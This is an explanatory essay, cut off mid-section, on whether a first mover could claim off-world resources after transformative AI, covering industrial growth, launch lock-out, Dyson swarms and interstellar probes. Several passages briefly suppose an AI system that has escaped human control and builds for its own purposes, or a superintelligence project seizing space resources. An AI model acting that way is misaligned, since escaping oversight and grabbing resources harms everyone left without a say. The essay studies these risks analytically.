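# Claims on space resources after transformative AI

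## The argument that space could be claimed too early

One question in AI governance and space policy is who, if anyone, should own or control the energy, matter and useful places beyond Earth once artificial intelligence makes it cheap to build there. Some researchers think that a single country, company or even AI system could take most of these resources before the rest of the world has decided how to use them, and that nobody could easily reverse the result. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how the world should prepare for very advanced AI.

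In a hypothetical case, a company gets two years ahead of its rivals in AI and robotics. Its AI systems design mining machines and factories, and its robots build them, first in a desert and later on the Moon, where the soil contains silicon, aluminium and iron. The lunar factories make solar collectors and launch them into orbit around the Sun. The collectors power more factories, which make more collectors. The company never declares ownership of anything, and its home government, which taxes it, does not want to interfere. Meanwhile, delegates to the United Nations committee on outer space in Vienna are in their fourth year of talks on whether a company may keep what it mines. By the time they have a draft, the company controls more energy than all the countries on Earth combined, and a vote against the company would change very little.

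Nobody can do this yet, but companies are making plans for the Moon. Elon Musk said in February 2026 that SpaceX would now put a lunar city first, with an uncrewed landing as early as 2027, according to *Who Legally Owns the Land When SpaceX Builds a City* (2026) by the Space Settlement Institute, a group that campaigns for private land claims in space. The diplomatic half of the example is easy to imagine. Sandler's *Governing Outer Space* (2025) describes space treaty-making as stalled because too many national interests compete and states have been retreating from binding multilateral rules. The UN committee does have a working group on space resources, but Moorhouse calls it slow-moving in *Space governance*, a profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

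### Terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition covers only the AI's effects, not how it works or whether it resembles a human mind.

Two processes could lead from transformative AI to large-scale building in space. The first is an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, so progress becomes very fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that, unless countries agree to slow down, AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Building in space also requires physical production, which could grow very fast in the second process, an industrial explosion, once robots and AI can build more robots and factories with little human labour. Until now, the supply of workers has limited how much a growing stock of machines could produce. MacAskill and Moorhouse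 argue that if robots can do nearly all skilled work, this limit disappears and the industrial base can double many times over. They expect this growth to start fairly gradually, since people will have to help build the first capable robots.

Off-world resources are energy, matter and useful locations beyond Earth, from orbits and asteroids to other galaxies. Locations count because an orbit can be valuable even where there is nothing to mine. The first mover is the state, company or AI system that first becomes able to use off-world resources on a large scale. An AI system could be the first mover if it had escaped human control and was building for its own purposes. Lock-in is a state of affairs that, once reached, is very unlikely to change for a very long time, so a monopoly that competitors wear down in thirty years does not count.

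The most important distinction here is between a legal claim and de facto control. A legal claim is an assertion of a right to a resource, which others are asked to recognise. De facto control is the practical ability to use the resource and keep others out, with or without a recognised right. The company in the example has control but never makes a claim. By contrast, the Space Settlement Institute wants legislation that would let established settlements claim and resell the territory around their bases, giving owners a right recognised on Earth to land they might hardly have touched.

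People who discuss the long-run future often conflate legal claims with de facto control. The essay *On owning galaxies* criticizes the belief that shares in AI companies will one day be exchangeable for moons and galaxies. That belief assumes that legal claims made before advanced AI will still determine who has de facto control after it. Someone who expects control to go to whoever has the robots will care much less about how legal claims are worded.

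Whether a claim is recognized can still affect who controls the resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if an exclusive grab for resources clearly violated international law, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could. On this view, the law could affect even an actor that ignored it.

### How much there is to claim

Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse put it at around two-billionths, though one two-billionth would be closer. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius *R* on a sphere of radius *d*, the distance between them, so it intercepts a fraction (*R*/2*d*)² of the light. With *R* at 6,371 kilometres and *d* at 149.6 million kilometres, the fraction is about 0.45 billionths, or one part in 2.2 billion. The difference does not affect the argument, since almost all of the Sun's energy misses Earth on either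 figure.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity produces energy equivalent to roughly 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Because only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output reaches Earth, the Sun emits something like twenty trillion times as much energy as people now produce. Materials that are scarce on Earth are also far more abundant in asteroids, moons and other planets. An economy that could build freely in the solar system would have room to grow long after one confined to Earth was using all the sunlight that reaches the planet.

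MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that spacecraft from Earth could possibly reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars, for a total of about a thousand billion billion stars. MacAskill concludes from this in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system.

He therefore gives two separate reasons to care about who gets space resources. Resources near the Sun could decide which country or company is strongest on Earth, perhaps within the lifetimes of people now alive. Resources around other stars hardly affect that contest, but their allocation could shape nearly everything that happens afterwards. A reader may accept one reason and reject the other, and several objections in later sections apply to only one.

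### The five premises

Proponents put the case in different ways and with different emphases. Its common core consists of five premises.

1. Advanced AI will bring off-world resources within practical reach quickly, over years or a few decades and not over centuries.
2. The first mover could take a dominating share of them before anyone else was able to follow.
3. The resulting distribution would last for a very long time.
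4. Existing space law would not prevent this.
5. Rules that states agree on early, before anyone has a decisive lead, could prevent it.

The conclusion is that the world should settle the question of off-world resources in advance, or else deliberately agree to hold it open.

If an intelligence explosion supplies the designs and an industrial explosion supplies the factories, space industry could develop in a few years rather than over the long period most people imagine. MacAskill thinks this is the step most often missing from official discussion. He writes that the relevant parties do not take proposals for governing space expansion seriously, presumably because they regard very rapid expansion as vanishingly unlikely within 10 to 30 years.

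A country could take a dominant share of space resources without a war. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a first mover that turns a temporary technological lead into a vast material one by being first to build, without attacking anyone and perhaps without making any other country poorer in absolute terms. They compare this to Russia, which enlarged its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better military technology. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, considers space resources as one way in which a single nation could come to control more than 99 per cent of global output. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.) Other scenarios involve keeping others out of space. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial*, Moorhouse raises the possibility that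 a bad actor could fill the orbits around Earth with debris, making launches prohibitively difficult for everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* lists seizing space resources and blocking others from following among the things that the first project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might quickly be able to do. It describes the list as speculative.

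The premise that early claims would be permanent rests on a different argument in each setting. Near the Sun, proponents argue that an economy thousands of times larger than its rivals could keep them from catching up. Between the stars, MacAskill and Moorhouse think that star systems are probably defence-dominant, meaning that holding one takes far fewer resources than seizing it. If so, the first allocation of star systems would last, because whoever arrived first could keep them.

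The main legal instrument is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Its non-appropriation principle, in Article II, bars states from making outer space or a celestial body their own. Proponents of the argument accept that this is a real rule but doubt that it reaches far enough. MacAskill notes that it remains unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty. Newer agreements have not filled the gap. The Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for space exploration, are voluntary, and Sandler observes that they have neither created binding commitments nor brought in all the major spacefaring powers. The premise covers both a law that does not forbid early claims and one that forbids them but cannot prevent them, and these two failures have different remedies.

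The last premise is needed to get from a forecast to a recommendation, because someone could accept the other four and conclude only that whoever wins the AI race will control the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that robust agreements, made far enough ahead, could replace an all-out race with a process that more countries accept and that rewards trade more than attempts at domination. They also argue that some agreements, such as those to share power after AGI, are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion. To support this premise, they need to explain why new rules would constrain a first mover if existing rules could not.

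The conclusion leaves a choice between agreeing on rules early and delaying decisions. In his 80,000 Hours profile, Moorhouse leans towards early agreement, for instance on how to allocate property or resolve disputes over it, because serious delay might need more multilateral agreement than is achievable. MacAskill is more open to delay in his essay of August 2025. He thinks people do not yet have the wisdom to make the right decisions on some matters, including the use of space resources, and he would like major commitments in such areas to expire unless renewed. The two positions are compatible, since an agreement to wait is also a rule that has to be negotiated and enforced.

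### Where the idea came from

The oldest part of the argument, which does not involve AI, comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He imagined a wave of colonists who settle around one star, launch "seeds" towards others, and repeat. Hanson argued that if nobody can enforce property rights in places that are still empty, selection leaves only the colonists with the highest sustainable average speed near the front, regardless of what they value or how well they use the places they pass through. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) added that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour "during a crucial era", which is close to the present argument's claim that there is a window for agreement.

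In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the opposite problem, expanding into space too late. He argued that every year of delay forgoes an extremely large number of lives worth living. Even so, he thought utilitarians should put safety first and maximise the probability that colonisation eventually happens at all, rather than hurry. This priority allows for patience, a theme the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill later took up with the idea of a long reflection, a period in which humanity avoids irreversible steps while it works out what is valuable.

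Moorhouse's profile *Space governance*, which a bibliographic entry dates to 2022, applied these ideas to practical policy. It described small, very fast probes that could build settlements from stored blueprints and then copy themselves. Because many could leave at once, he wrote, the decisions behind them might be difficult to reverse. He quoted Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on the long-run effects of AI, as saying that whoever runs the expansion could fix who is in charge of the settlements "in a way that is stable for many billions of years". Moorhouse estimated that 400 to 500 people worked directly on space governance, and that fewer than five of them focused on the very long term. He called the case very speculative, and 80,000 Hours ranked the problem below its top priorities.

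Forethought's 2025 papers added a timetable. Hanson's colonists could have set out in any century, but in MacAskill and Moorhouse's account the critical decisions might come within a few years of AI taking over most research. For those who accept this forecast, the question is now one for current governments rather than distant descendants.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which those governments act. The group describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China intervene, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. An epilogue and a supplement set out a plan for dividing the galaxies. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team took this material out of the main text because they feared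 that policymakers in Washington would find talk of galaxy auctions too strange.

The following month Forethought published *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), which builds on a passing remark in that supplement. It suggests that every spacecraft leaving for another star should carry a superintelligent AI able to enforce a small set of universal rules there, including respect for property and a ban on wasteful racing. The proposal acknowledges that installing such an AI everywhere would itself be a lock-in event, and it favors delaying the probes, if necessary, until people have reflected enough to choose the rules.

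## How a first mover could outgrow everyone else from space

A lead in AI can become a lead in space only through physical production. Someone has to dig, smelt, build and launch, and until now every new mine or factory has needed more people to run it. So the first two premises, that space resources will soon be within reach and that one actor could take a dominant share of them, depend on how factories on Earth develop.

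### Robots that build robots

Another Forethought article, *The industrial explosion*, divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. Davidson and MacAskill say in the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the third is atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines would assemble products atom by atom. Nobody has built such machines, but the argument about space does not depend on them.

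The middle stage matters most. A robot factory needs steel, motors, chips, electricity and a building. If robots can do the work in all the industries that supply these things, the owners can invest part of each year's output in more mines, power plants and factories, so the next year's output will be larger.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) gives the most careful estimate of how fast an automated economy could grow. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, started with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He replaced human labour with robots and chips, which the economy must also produce, and used a method from John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which that economy could expand. In his model, physical output doubled roughly every year, or in well under two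 years once he allowed for construction time. If people consumed half the output instead of reinvesting it, doubling took 20 months.

These figures are for an economy that is already automated. Binder expects slower growth during the build-up, because capable robots and the machine tools for making more of them are still scarce. In his model, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. He assumes no new technology, which probably makes the long-run estimate too low, although he also leaves out the rising cost of raw materials as the best deposits run out.

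MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar range with a rougher calculation. Suppose an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and three-quarters of factories are copying themselves at any time. The number of factories then grows by a factor of 1.75 every two years and doubles in about two and a half. Robots might multiply faster. A robot that cost $100,000 and did the work of five people earning $50,000 a year each would pay for itself in under six months, even with running costs of $25,000 a year. Its owner could then use the earnings to buy another.

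MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention fruit flies, which have brains, digestion and limbs and can double their total mass in less than a week. They use the example to show that complicated machinery can copy itself quickly, not to predict that industry will grow this fast. The comparison is weak evidence about factories, since a fly's food already contains most of the complex chemicals it needs, whereas a factory on an asteroid would have to start from rock.

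### Limits on Earth and in space

Growth of this kind would reach its limit much sooner on Earth than in space. Humanity's energy production could grow about ten-thousandfold, or between thirteen and fourteen doublings, before it matched all the sunlight that reaches the planet. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the first hundredfold increase would need the sunlight that falls on less than 2 per cent of the oceans.

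Heat could cap energy use on Earth at a lower level. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and energy from nuclear fusion, or from sunlight beamed down from orbit, would add to what the planet already absorbs. In a simple radiation balance, Earth would warm by about one degree if energy use from such sources grew a hundredfold, and by about nine degrees if it grew a thousandfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as the incoming sunlight would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Solar panels on Earth's surface avoid most of this problem because they use energy that would arrive anyway, but they take up land or sea.

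The limit is far higher in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that solar farms capturing 0.1 per cent of the Sun's output, and turning a tenth of that into useful work, would supply more than a billion times the energy people use today. A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings, and an economy that had reached the limit on Earth would have completed just under half of them.

Raw materials are less likely to stop growth early. Binder finds that mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in the cost of mining would slow the economy only slightly. He makes an exception for oil, because at today's production costs an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double in size.

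### What a year's lead is worth

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the economics of advanced AI, illustrates why the speed of doubling matters with a stock of machines that doubles every month. In a year, the stock grows by a factor of 2¹², or 4,096. A country that starts a year before its rival will have 4,096 machines for each one the rival has, and it will reach the asteroids first.

This example works even if growth doesn't accelerate, as long as the doubling time is very short compared with the lead. The table shows how the result changes for two countries that start at the same size and grow at the same steady rate, but with one starting a year after the other. In the third column, both countries draw on a shared stock of resources, such as the asteroids, until it runs out.

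| Doubling time | Leader's size relative to follower's | Leader's share when the stock runs out | Time to grow ten-thousandfold | Time to grow a billionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 1.3 times | 57% | 33 years | 75 years |
| 1 year | 2 times | 67% | 13 years | 30 years |
| 6 months | 4 times | 80% | 6.6 years | 15 years |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 99.98% | 13 months | 2.5 years |

At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, a one-year lead would leave two large powers, one twice the size of the other. Binder calculates that a two-year lead means four times the production. At this rate, a leader would need a lead of six to seven years to end up with 99 per cent of the asteroids. Shulman's conclusion therefore depends on monthly doublings, which are much faster than anything Binder gets from existing production methods.

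MacAskill and Moorhouse have a different argument, in which a modest lead becomes decisive because growth keeps speeding up. They expect this because a larger industrial base also makes more chips and robots, which run more AI, which finds ways to make industry more efficient. Doubling the base would then more than double its output. In their toy model, a country's output at time *t* is e^(*t*^*n*), where *n* controls how sharply growth accelerates. Country A is a constant time *c* ahead of country B on the same curve, so the ratio of their outputs is

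e^((*t* + *c*)^*n*) / e^(*t*^*n*) = e^((*t* + *c*)^*n* − *t*^*n*).

With *n* = 2 and *c* = 1, the exponent becomes (*t* + 1)² − *t*², which is 2*t* + 1. At *t* = 0, A produces 2.7 times as much as B. The ratio rises to about 20 at *t* = 1 and 148 at *t* = 2, when A produces more than 99 per cent of the two countries' combined output. The ratio rises even though A stays just one unit of time ahead, because each successive unit of time brings more growth.

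Under plain exponential growth this does not happen. With *n* = 1 the exponent is *c*, and A remains 2.7 times as large as B, so B's share of the total never shrinks. The absolute gap between them still widens, which could matter for military power.

The model also leaves out several things that could help B, namely limits to growth and B's ability to attack A, trade with it or copy its technology. Davidson takes copying most seriously in his own version of the argument. Imitating an invention is usually easier than making it, so a follower can move along the curve faster than the leader did. He concludes that the United States or China probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks stopping the spread might be easier than it sounds, because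 a laboratory staffed by AI systems would have no human employees for a foreign power to recruit as spies.

### Dominance without war

In these examples the leader gets ahead simply by building first. Once its lead in production is large enough, it can make more of any weapon than all its rivals combined, and it may never have to use them. Binder makes the same point about automated economies on Earth, where a country with few people but many factories could build and operate a larger arsenal than a far more populous one.

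MacAskill and Moorhouse's comparison with Russia, whose territory grew fifty-fold, is partly apt. Most of the land lay to the east, where Russia could take it without defeating the other great powers of Europe. But the figure depends heavily on the starting date, because Muscovy had already expanded a great deal by the middle of the sixteenth century. Unlike the asteroids, Siberia was also inhabited, and Russia fought its people for the land. Although Russia became the largest country in the world, it did not come to dominate Europe, because it could not put most of its new land to productive use. A first mover in space would need automated industry to avoid the same result.

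Rivals might also use force to stop the leader from pulling ahead, a possibility Davidson sets aside. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss the related danger that a great power which expects another to overtake it may start a war while it can still win. Even a country that planned only to build solar collectors could provoke such a war if others believed they would soon be helpless. The leader could therefore achieve dominance without war only if its rivals noticed too late or judged an attack too dangerous. Nuclear weapons make the second condition more plausible, at least at first.

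### Launch and orbital data centres in 2026

Everything sent to space now is launched from Earth, which is expensive because of the planet's gravity. Freeing a kilogram from Earth takes about 22 times as much energy as freeing one from the Moon, and rockets have to lift their own fuel as well. A country with factories on the Moon could avoid much of this cost. *Strategic Implications of Lunar Mass Drivers* (2026), a report from the American Foreign Policy Council, describes electrically powered launchers that could throw cargo off the lunar surface with little or no propellant on board, and points out that they would also be large cannons.

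Customers pay roughly $3,000 per kilogram to launch cargo into low orbit on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. SpaceX already launches most of the mass that reaches orbit each year, much of it for its own Starlink network. Its much larger Starship, designed to be fully reusable, could increase that lead. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. That forecast depends on a rocket that has yet to enter full service, and it would be wrong if China built a comparable one soon afterwards.

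Orbital data centres are the most likely reason for anyone to put very large amounts of hardware in space in the next few years. They would be solar-powered satellites full of AI chips. In some orbits, a solar panel receives nearly constant sunlight and, over time, five to seven times as much usable energy as one on the ground. Google is researching orbital data centres through Project Suncatcher, and investors' interest in orbital computing contributed to SpaceX's $75 billion stock market flotation in June 2026.

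Parrack, the lead author of Forethought's report on orbital data centres, thinks the case for them depends on Starship bringing launch costs down to around $100 per kilogram or less. He is less worried about cooling, a common objection because a satellite can shed heat only by radiating it. A reader who commented on the report was much more sceptical about Starship, giving less than a 5 per cent chance that launch costs would reach $100 per kilogram, or that the rocket would fly daily, by 2032. The reader said that Forethought's optimistic scenario has a launch cost of $50 per kilogram and its conservative one $250.

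Even $250 would be more than 90 per cent below Falcon 9 prices. A data centre in orbit would still fall far short of an industrial explosion in space, because factories on Earth would make its chips and panels. But it would pay for the rockets and provide practice in running large machines in space. If SpaceX were the only company that could launch cheaply, it would also control access to one of the cheapest places to run AI.

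### Locking others out

A country with this sort of advantage might try to prevent others from catching up. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) examines two ways of doing so. Soft lock-out means raising rivals' costs by occupying scarce places or radio frequencies first, without force. Hard lock-out means using force to stop rivals from reaching space at all.

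A first mover could attempt a soft lock-out by filling the sunniest orbits with data centres or taking the best sites on the Moon, though whether the law allows this is a separate question. Stone and colleagues estimate that these measures would add $49 billion to $73 billion to a rival's costs, an increase of roughly 5 to 7 per cent on a total of about $1 trillion for building a comparable presence in space. A government willing to spend $1 trillion would hardly give up because of that. Occupying the best places in the solar system would not be enough to shut others out, because too many adequate ones would remain.

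Hard lock-out relies on rockets having to leave from Earth. The first mover would put interceptors in orbit and use them to destroy other countries' rockets during launch. It would need many interceptors, because satellites in low orbit move constantly and only a few are near a given launch site at any moment. Stone and colleagues put the initial cost at $150 billion to $390 billion, and the cost over twenty years at $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion. The United States could afford this. It is already pursuing Golden Dome, a missile defence system estimated to cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years.

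Such a system might not work even if a first mover could afford it. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, reject the whole project that Stone and colleagues use for comparison. Lock-out is easier than missile defence in some respects. Missile defence has to stop nearly every warhead, since a single one can destroy a city, while a lock-out that stopped four rockets in five might make a rival's space programme hopeless. Cargo rockets also leave from known sites and usually burn for longer than missiles do. But a lock-out has to hold for years against an opponent who can study it and try again.

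Stone and colleagues based their cost estimate on today's launch sites. A rival could build more and launch many rockets at once to exhaust the interceptors. It could also attack the interceptors with anti-satellite weapons or threaten war on Earth. Parrack and Davidson add jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on the leader's own launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it.

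In September 2026 the US Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, said that the country had weapons in orbit. *The tragedy of the orbital commons* (Salter, 2026) describes this as the end of decades of deliberate ambiguity. Meink would not say what kind of weapons or how many, so the announcement is no evidence that the United States could block launches. *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor* (Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) argues that a surprise attack in space matters less than the ability to keep launching through a long war. If that is right, the side with more rockets has an advantage even without interceptors, but it has to protect its factories and launch sites on the ground.

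Stone and colleagues report that Forethought's earlier work found that deliberately creating debris, a cruder way of blocking space, is ineffective. According to *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, rockets carry little shielding now because collisions are so unlikely, and designers could add more, though the added weight would be large but manageable. In a reply to readers, the article's author thought debris was more likely to make catching up expensive than to trap anyone on Earth.

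Overall, Stone and colleagues think lock-out would probably not be decisive. They give a 10 per cent chance to a baseline case in which power in space reflects power on Earth. They give 85 per cent to a "serious" case in which the first mover's growth in space gives it a large lead that a well-resourced follower could still make up, and 5 per cent to a case in which hard lock-out gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to dominate everyone else without effective opposition. They believe there are other routes to such an advantage through space, but they assign these no separate probability, since their three cases already add up to 100 per cent.

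On these numbers, the premise that a first mover could take a dominating share of the solar system's resources before anyone else could follow is more likely false than true. A weaker version still holds, because only a few countries could afford to make up a large lead. In the serious case, two or three powers would probably divide those resources and everyone else would get very little, which would still trouble people who want the whole world to have a say.

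### Whether Earth would settle the contest first

Jordan Stone, who studies space governance at Imperial College London, had earlier given space a larger role. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, he describes three successive chances for one actor to take lasting control. The contest begins on Earth, with superintelligent AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody wins there, it moves to the Sun's energy, and then, if there is still no winner, to the rest of the galaxy. Stone guesses that about 70 per cent of the long-term future will be determined on Earth, about 30 per cent around the Sun, and a negligible share among the stars. He argues that a power that controlled the Sun's energy could stop others from leaving for the stars.

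Stone is mainly concerned about a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. An actor could mine asteroids, turn the material into collectors and use their power to mine more. The process starts slowly. In a plan that Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg published in 2013, gathering the material takes 31 years, and 99 per cent of the mining happens in the last four. Stone expects a full swarm to take between 20 and 60 years, but calls this range his subjective opinion.

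Stone also calculates the cost of catching up. Four years after the first mover starts, its collecting area is about 80 times its original size. If the first mover had spent $500 million, a rival would have to spend $40 billion to match it at once. That is just over half of what SpaceX raised in its flotation, so several governments could afford it if they noticed in time. After five years, the collecting area is about 150 times its original size. If the collectors kept multiplying at the fifth year's pace, the cost of catching up would pass $10 trillion in the thirteenth year.

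Davidson objected to this account in the comments on Stone's article. He thinks Earth has so much room for growth that accelerating growth there would give one country a decisive advantage before space mattered. In that case the contest around the Sun would matter little, since the winner on Earth could decide who goes there.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy model supports him. If an output of 1 in the model equals the world economy's present energy use, then A's output is e⁹, or about 8,100 times the starting level, when A is 148 times as large as B. This is still below the ten-thousandfold limit set by Earth's sunlight. If growth were limited to a thousandfold to avoid overheating the planet, A would still be about 70 times as large as B when it reached that limit. In both cases, A dominates B without using space. Space would change the outcome mainly if growth accelerated less than this,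 or if copying kept the two countries close in size while they grew on Earth.

Stone replied that while the leader put its resources into industry on Earth, a weaker country might invest unusually heavily in space, or expand an existing mining business there until it was too big to catch. Earth's economy would eventually reach its limits while the one in space continued to grow. Stone admits that he would fear a superintelligence on Earth even if he controlled a Dyson swarm, so his argument is strongest when no country has a large lead in AI. He also told Davidson that the contest around the Sun might not matter very much.

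Other readers doubted that anyone could build industry in space so quickly. One compared today's efforts to use materials in space to a medieval blacksmith, and a self-replicating factory on an asteroid to a modern battery plant. Closing that gap might take a research programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to keep secret. Radiation damages equipment, and sending power between planets is difficult. Stone agreed that a shortage of some rare material, for onboard computers or spacecraft thrusters, could limit how fast that industry grows.

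This objection carries weight because Binder's estimate is for a complete industrial economy, whose 402 industries supply one another on Earth, with air, water and roads already there. A settlement on the Moon would have only a few of those industries at first and would have to import the rest of what it needed. Suppose it could make 95 per cent of each new machine by weight but had to bring the remaining 5 per cent, mostly chips and precision parts, from Earth. Every tonne launched would then support twenty tonnes of new machines, but the settlement could still grow no faster than its supply of launches. Explosive growth in space would have to wait until factories there could make nearly everything, including the chips. Better AI might shorten that wait a great deal. If it did not, followers would have years to build their own rockets.

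Another objection is that rivals would start early too. One of Stone's readers accepted that a one-year gap would be decisive and argued that no such gap would therefore open between countries with the necessary technology. When an economy can double every month, waiting a year would be like the United States choosing not to grow for a century. Binder also expects competition to push countries to automate, even if some would prefer to hold back.

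That assumes rivals can see what the leader is doing. Stone suggests that a company could pass off the early stages of a Dyson swarm as ordinary asteroid mining. The collectors would be only millimetres thick and hard to detect from Earth, particularly on the far side of the Sun. He is only about 20 per cent confident that this could succeed, and even then not for long. The preparations would be much harder to hide, since they would involve thousands of launches and years of testing in an industry that rival governments already watch closely.

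Stone is not sure that several countries could share the Sun's energy peacefully, even if they started together. Collectors closer to the Sun would shade those further out, so each country would have a reason to build inside its rivals' orbits. They could keep moving inwards until the collectors began to melt or became too expensive to cool, so whoever had the most heat-resistant design could take the sunlight from everyone further out.

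## Whether claims on other stars would last

Around the Sun, a rival with enough money could probably still catch up several years after a first mover started. Proponents of the third premise, permanence, think this chance would disappear once settlement reached other stars. In their view, whoever arrived first would keep what they found, and their institutions might pursue the same goals for millions of years. These two claims need separate support, because a star's holders could keep it but change their goals.

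### What it costs to send probes everywhere

Most plans for settling other stars rely on self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material at their destination. The sender launches only a small package, which lands on an asteroid, builds solar panels and a factory, and then makes more probes or whatever else its designers wanted there.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated what it would take to send such probes to every galaxy within reach. They wanted to know why nobody has seen any aliens, since a civilisation only somewhat more advanced than humanity could apparently spread between galaxies. They allowed any technology that has a counterpart in nature, and assumed that machines will eventually be able to do any task that people can. They chose a replicator of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms, by analogy with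 an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grows into a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, the weight of a replicator that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 using much more conservative technology.

Accelerating a mass *m* to a speed *v* takes (γ − 1)*mc*² of energy, where *c* is the speed of light and γ is 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At 99 per cent of light speed, γ is about 7.09, so a one-kilogram probe needs 6.09 × 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, or about 5.5 × 10¹⁷. This is roughly what the world now uses in eight hours. Armstrong and Sandberg's paper lists a figure ten times larger, but this is a misprint, since its totals use the correct one. Sending one probe to each of the 10 billion galaxies in Forethought's estimate would take 5.5 × 10²⁷ joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules per second, so it produces that much in 14 to 15 seconds.

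Armstrong and Sandberg assume that solar collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable energy, and that the launchers, which could be long electromagnetic guns or lasers, waste half of that. These losses raise the time needed to collect the launch energy to almost a minute and a half. Armstrong and Sandberg would also send 40 probes to each galaxy in case of collisions, which brings the total to just under an hour.

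The one-kilogram probe also has no rocket to stop with. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest it only for the most distant galaxies, because the expansion of the universe would slow it on the way. Even then, slowing down would take an extremely long time. A drifting object's momentum falls in proportion as space stretches, so slowing from 99 to 50 per cent of light speed would take a twelvefold expansion. For nearer galaxies the probe would need a rocket, or perhaps a magnetic sail that brakes against the galaxy's magnetic field. The table lists the versions they analysed, each with a 30-gram replicator. The last column shows how long a complete swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would take to supply the energy.

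| Braking method | Mass at launch | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Time to supply the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

The results depend heavily on the rocket. A fission rocket that had to stop a 30-gram replicator from 99 per cent of light speed would weigh more than Jupiter. The replicator's size matters too. If each one weighed 500 tonnes, the launches would need about 17 million times as much energy, equal to roughly 750 to 11,400 years of the swarm's output rather than a few hours of it. That is still short compared with journeys of millions or billions of years.

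Dust is the other weak point. At 99 per cent of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the force of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the probe can survive a speck of this size but nothing heavier, and that it folds up to the width of a fingertip for the journey. The number of probes needed for one to get through grows exponentially with the dust's density. With ten times as much dust as they assume, their formula gives hundreds of trillions of probes for each of the farthest galaxies instead of 40. Space inside the Milky Way is also much dustier than space between galaxies, so the probes might have to launch from bases outside it.

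Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for building the swarm would use up the planet Mercury. Stone rebuilt their model while working on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* and found that it leaves out what it would take to refine materials and build infrastructure. He doubts that anyone would dismantle Mercury, but he thinks advanced AI could make and place each collector in less than the five years Armstrong and Sandberg allow.

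However, a first mover would not need a complete swarm. The solar farms described earlier, which capture only 0.1 per cent of the Sun's output, could power 10 billion one-kilogram launches in a little over three days. Lack of energy is therefore unlikely to stop an advanced industrial civilisation from sending probes to other stars. Building a small machine that survives the trip, stops at its destination and then copies itself is much harder, and nobody knows how to do it.

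### Whether anyone could catch up

A rival with faster probes might reach a star first even if an earlier probe was already travelling near light speed. People who worry about early launches often say that nobody could catch such a probe, which is true of rivals with equally fast probes.

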